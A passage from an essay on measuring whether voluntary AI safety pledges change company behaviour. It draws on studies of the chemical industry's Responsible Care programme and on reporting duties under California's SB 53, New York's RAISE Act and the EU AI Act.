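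Preparation causes the opposite error, making the estimate too low. Companies often help to negotiate a pledge and may start keeping it before they sign. If signatories had raised their share from 30% to 40% during the negotiations, the pledge's effect would include that rise. Their gain measured from 30% would be 40 points, and the others' gain would still be 20, so the estimate would double to 20 points.

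The calculation also underestimates the pledge's effect if other companies copy signatories. If copying accounts for five points of the others' 20-point rise, the pledge raised signatories' share by 15 points and the others' by five, but the calculation still gives 10.

A new law can distort the result in either direction. If it made every developer publish, both groups would reach 100%, a gain of 60 points for signatories and 70 for the others, and the pledge would appear to have reduced publication. If the law covered only the largest developers, and most of those had signed, the law's effect would look like an effect of the pledge.

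### The chemical industry's experience

Economists have made this kind of comparison for Responsible Care, a voluntary programme of the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created it in 1989. Public trust had collapsed after events such as the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

The association required all its members to join the programme, which had six codes with more than 100 management practices but let companies set their own targets for cutting pollution. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short by the time of the first major study.

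King and Lenox published that study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a US government database where factories above a certain size have reported their toxic chemical emissions since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

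King and Lenox found that larger companies, better-known companies, and companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members kept cutting theirs at roughly the same pace.

When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this method depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest conclusion is that they found no sign that members improved faster.

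Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons for companies to join the programme that had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant would join too, although nobody was pressing that plant to pollute less. If the Louisiana plant then changed more than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a plausible cause. The method fails if the company copies cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

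| | King and Lenox | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1987–1996 | 1988–2001 |
| Plants | 3,606 | 3,278 |
| Companies | About 1,500 | 1,759 |
| Members compared with others | Slower improvement, or no significant difference | 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution |

The 15.9% increase would have cancelled about four years of progress, since pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all plants in the sample. But an earlier version of the study with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no effect on average, and only some of its calculations showed increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee. So the evidence that the programme failed to cut pollution is stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

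Simpler comparisons would have made the programme look like a success. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in the years King and Lenox studied. In the earlier version of the later study, air pollution per employee fell 11.8% a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, and only 2.6% a year at other plants. Members probably had more easy cuts to make because they started out dirtier. King and Lenox found that the worst polluters generally improved fastest.

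King and Lenox suggest that members may have done no better because membership worked as a "smoke screen", making it harder for outsiders to tell good members from bad ones. A company could join, gain a better reputation and make little effort. They also suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members, which would help explain why those companies sped up.

In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes have outside pressure and impartial checks on compliance. He writes that a US government report credited his and Lenox's study with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. Responsible Care did not require outside certification before 2002, so neither study shows how well it would work with independent checks. Economists also disagree about whether other voluntary schemes reduce pollution.

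AI researchers would struggle to repeat these studies. The chemical database began before the programme, covered both members and non-members, and used the same units for every company. It also covered more than a thousand companies, while 20 signed the Seoul pledge.

Researchers might still find companies that signed an AI pledge for reasons unrelated to safety. Samsung and Naver are South Korean, and their government co-hosted the Seoul summit, which gave them a diplomatic reason to sign. Two companies are too few to estimate the effect of signing, but a future summit with many local signatories might provide enough.

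### What to measure at AI companies

A published safety report is an output, so a good evaluation would also need to measure what companies do. The table lists some possible measures. Companies hold most of the data, and they could improve on all of these measures without making their models safer.

| Measure | Who holds the data | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Days between outside testing and release | The company and its testers | Give testers an unfinished model early and change it later |
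| Safety staff | The company, with some clues in public job profiles | Move existing staff to a team with "safety" in its name |
| Computing power for safety work | The company | Count ordinary product improvements as safety research |
| Delayed or cancelled releases | The company, and evaluators who see its plans | Plan for an unrealistically early date, then "delay" |
| Security audits | The company and its auditors | Limit the audit to its best-protected systems |
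| Incidents | The company, victims and regulators | Look less hard, or define "incident" narrowly |

Testing time should be measured from when testers receive the version the company intends to release. Even then, a shorter period isn't always worse, because automated tests can do in a day what once took a week. An evaluator would also need to know which tests the company ran.

Staff and computing power are easy to count but are weak evidence of results. Responsible Care had the same weakness, since its codes required companies to manage pollution in certain ways but not to reduce it by any particular amount. It also matters whether a company promises a share of its current or its future computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. If a company's total computing power grows fivefold after such a promise, the same amount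 is only 4% of the new total.

Delays are the most informative measure because they cost money, but outsiders can identify a delay only if they know the original plan, which they didn't for GPT-6 Astra. Companies could give an independent evaluator their release schedule every three months. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI would be an obvious choice. A company could still list unrealistically early dates to make its releases look delayed, but the evaluator could detect this because releases would slip as often after good test results as after bad ones.

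The number of audits is weak evidence that a company changed its behaviour. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies say which parts of their reports independent auditors have checked, who the auditors were, when they did it, and what they found. An evaluator could then track how many serious faults found in one audit remained at the next, which is harder to fake than the number of audits.

A company's reported incidents can rise even when its safety improves. Suppose a company had 50 incidents in one year and detected 20% of them, so it reported 10. The next year it monitors its models better and detects 50%, while the true number falls to 30. It now reports 15, a 50% increase, although actual incidents have fallen by 40%. King and Lenox similarly worried that members of Responsible Care might look dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately. For AI, reports from victims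 and security researchers would be a useful check, because they don't depend on how closely the company monitors its models.

### Records from new laws

The chemical studies were possible because factories had to report their emissions whether or not they joined the programme. Laws on advanced AI are starting to create similar reporting duties, though regulators will see more of what companies report than researchers will.

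| Law | Records | Who sees them | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A report on each new frontier model, with summaries of risk assessments from large developers | The public | January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents, and large developers' assessments of risks from using their own models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
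| California's SB 53 | A yearly summary of incidents, without company names | The public | January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | The public | January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | State officials | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, and reports of serious incidents with the most powerful models | The EU's AI Office, on request for the documentation | August 2025 |

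These records begin too late to test the 2023 White House commitments or the 2024 Seoul pledge, because there is no comparable record of what companies did before they signed. They may be more useful for the White House Accord of September 2026, because California's reports on new models began about nine months earlier and also cover large developers that did not sign. For example, a researcher could check whether signatories start to involve outside evaluators in more of their risk assessments than other companies do, since SB 53 requires large developers to describe how much those evaluators were involved.

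The comparison would still have the same problems as the invented example. Few companies make frontier models, and nine months is a short baseline. New York's law also takes effect the day after the accord's first deadlines, so either could cause a change in early 2027.

Incident data will be harder to use. California's yearly summary will combine incidents from all companies, so researchers won't be able to separate signatories from others. Because there are so few developers, even a total for signatories alone might reveal which company had a particular incident. State officials could compare the two groups themselves and publish only the result.

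The law also defines critical incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a serious security failure that hurts nobody may never enter the record. None of these laws requires companies to publish how many safety staff they employ, how much computing power those staff use, or which releases they have delayed.

### Following one decision

Because there are few AI companies, the best evidence may come from detailed histories of single decisions. Oliver and Parolin tried this with the midwifery report, but had to rely mostly on people's memories. Inside a company, an evaluator could use dated documents.

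Suppose a company plans in March to release a model on 1 June without outside testing. In April it signs a pledge to have its models tested. In May its lawyers add outside testing to the release checklist and cite the pledge. The testers find a serious fault, and the company fixes it and releases the model on 20 June. Records of these events would show that the pledge very probably led to the testing, and that the testing led to a fix and a 19-day delay. If the checklist had already included outside testing in February, the delay would not be evidence that the pledge changed the company's behaviour.

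A single case can't show how often this happens, and a company that expects an inspection can mention a pledge in its minutes for show. The March plan is harder to fake if an outsider received a copy at the time. It would be worth asking for a copy before a company signs a pledge, because nobody can collect one afterwards.
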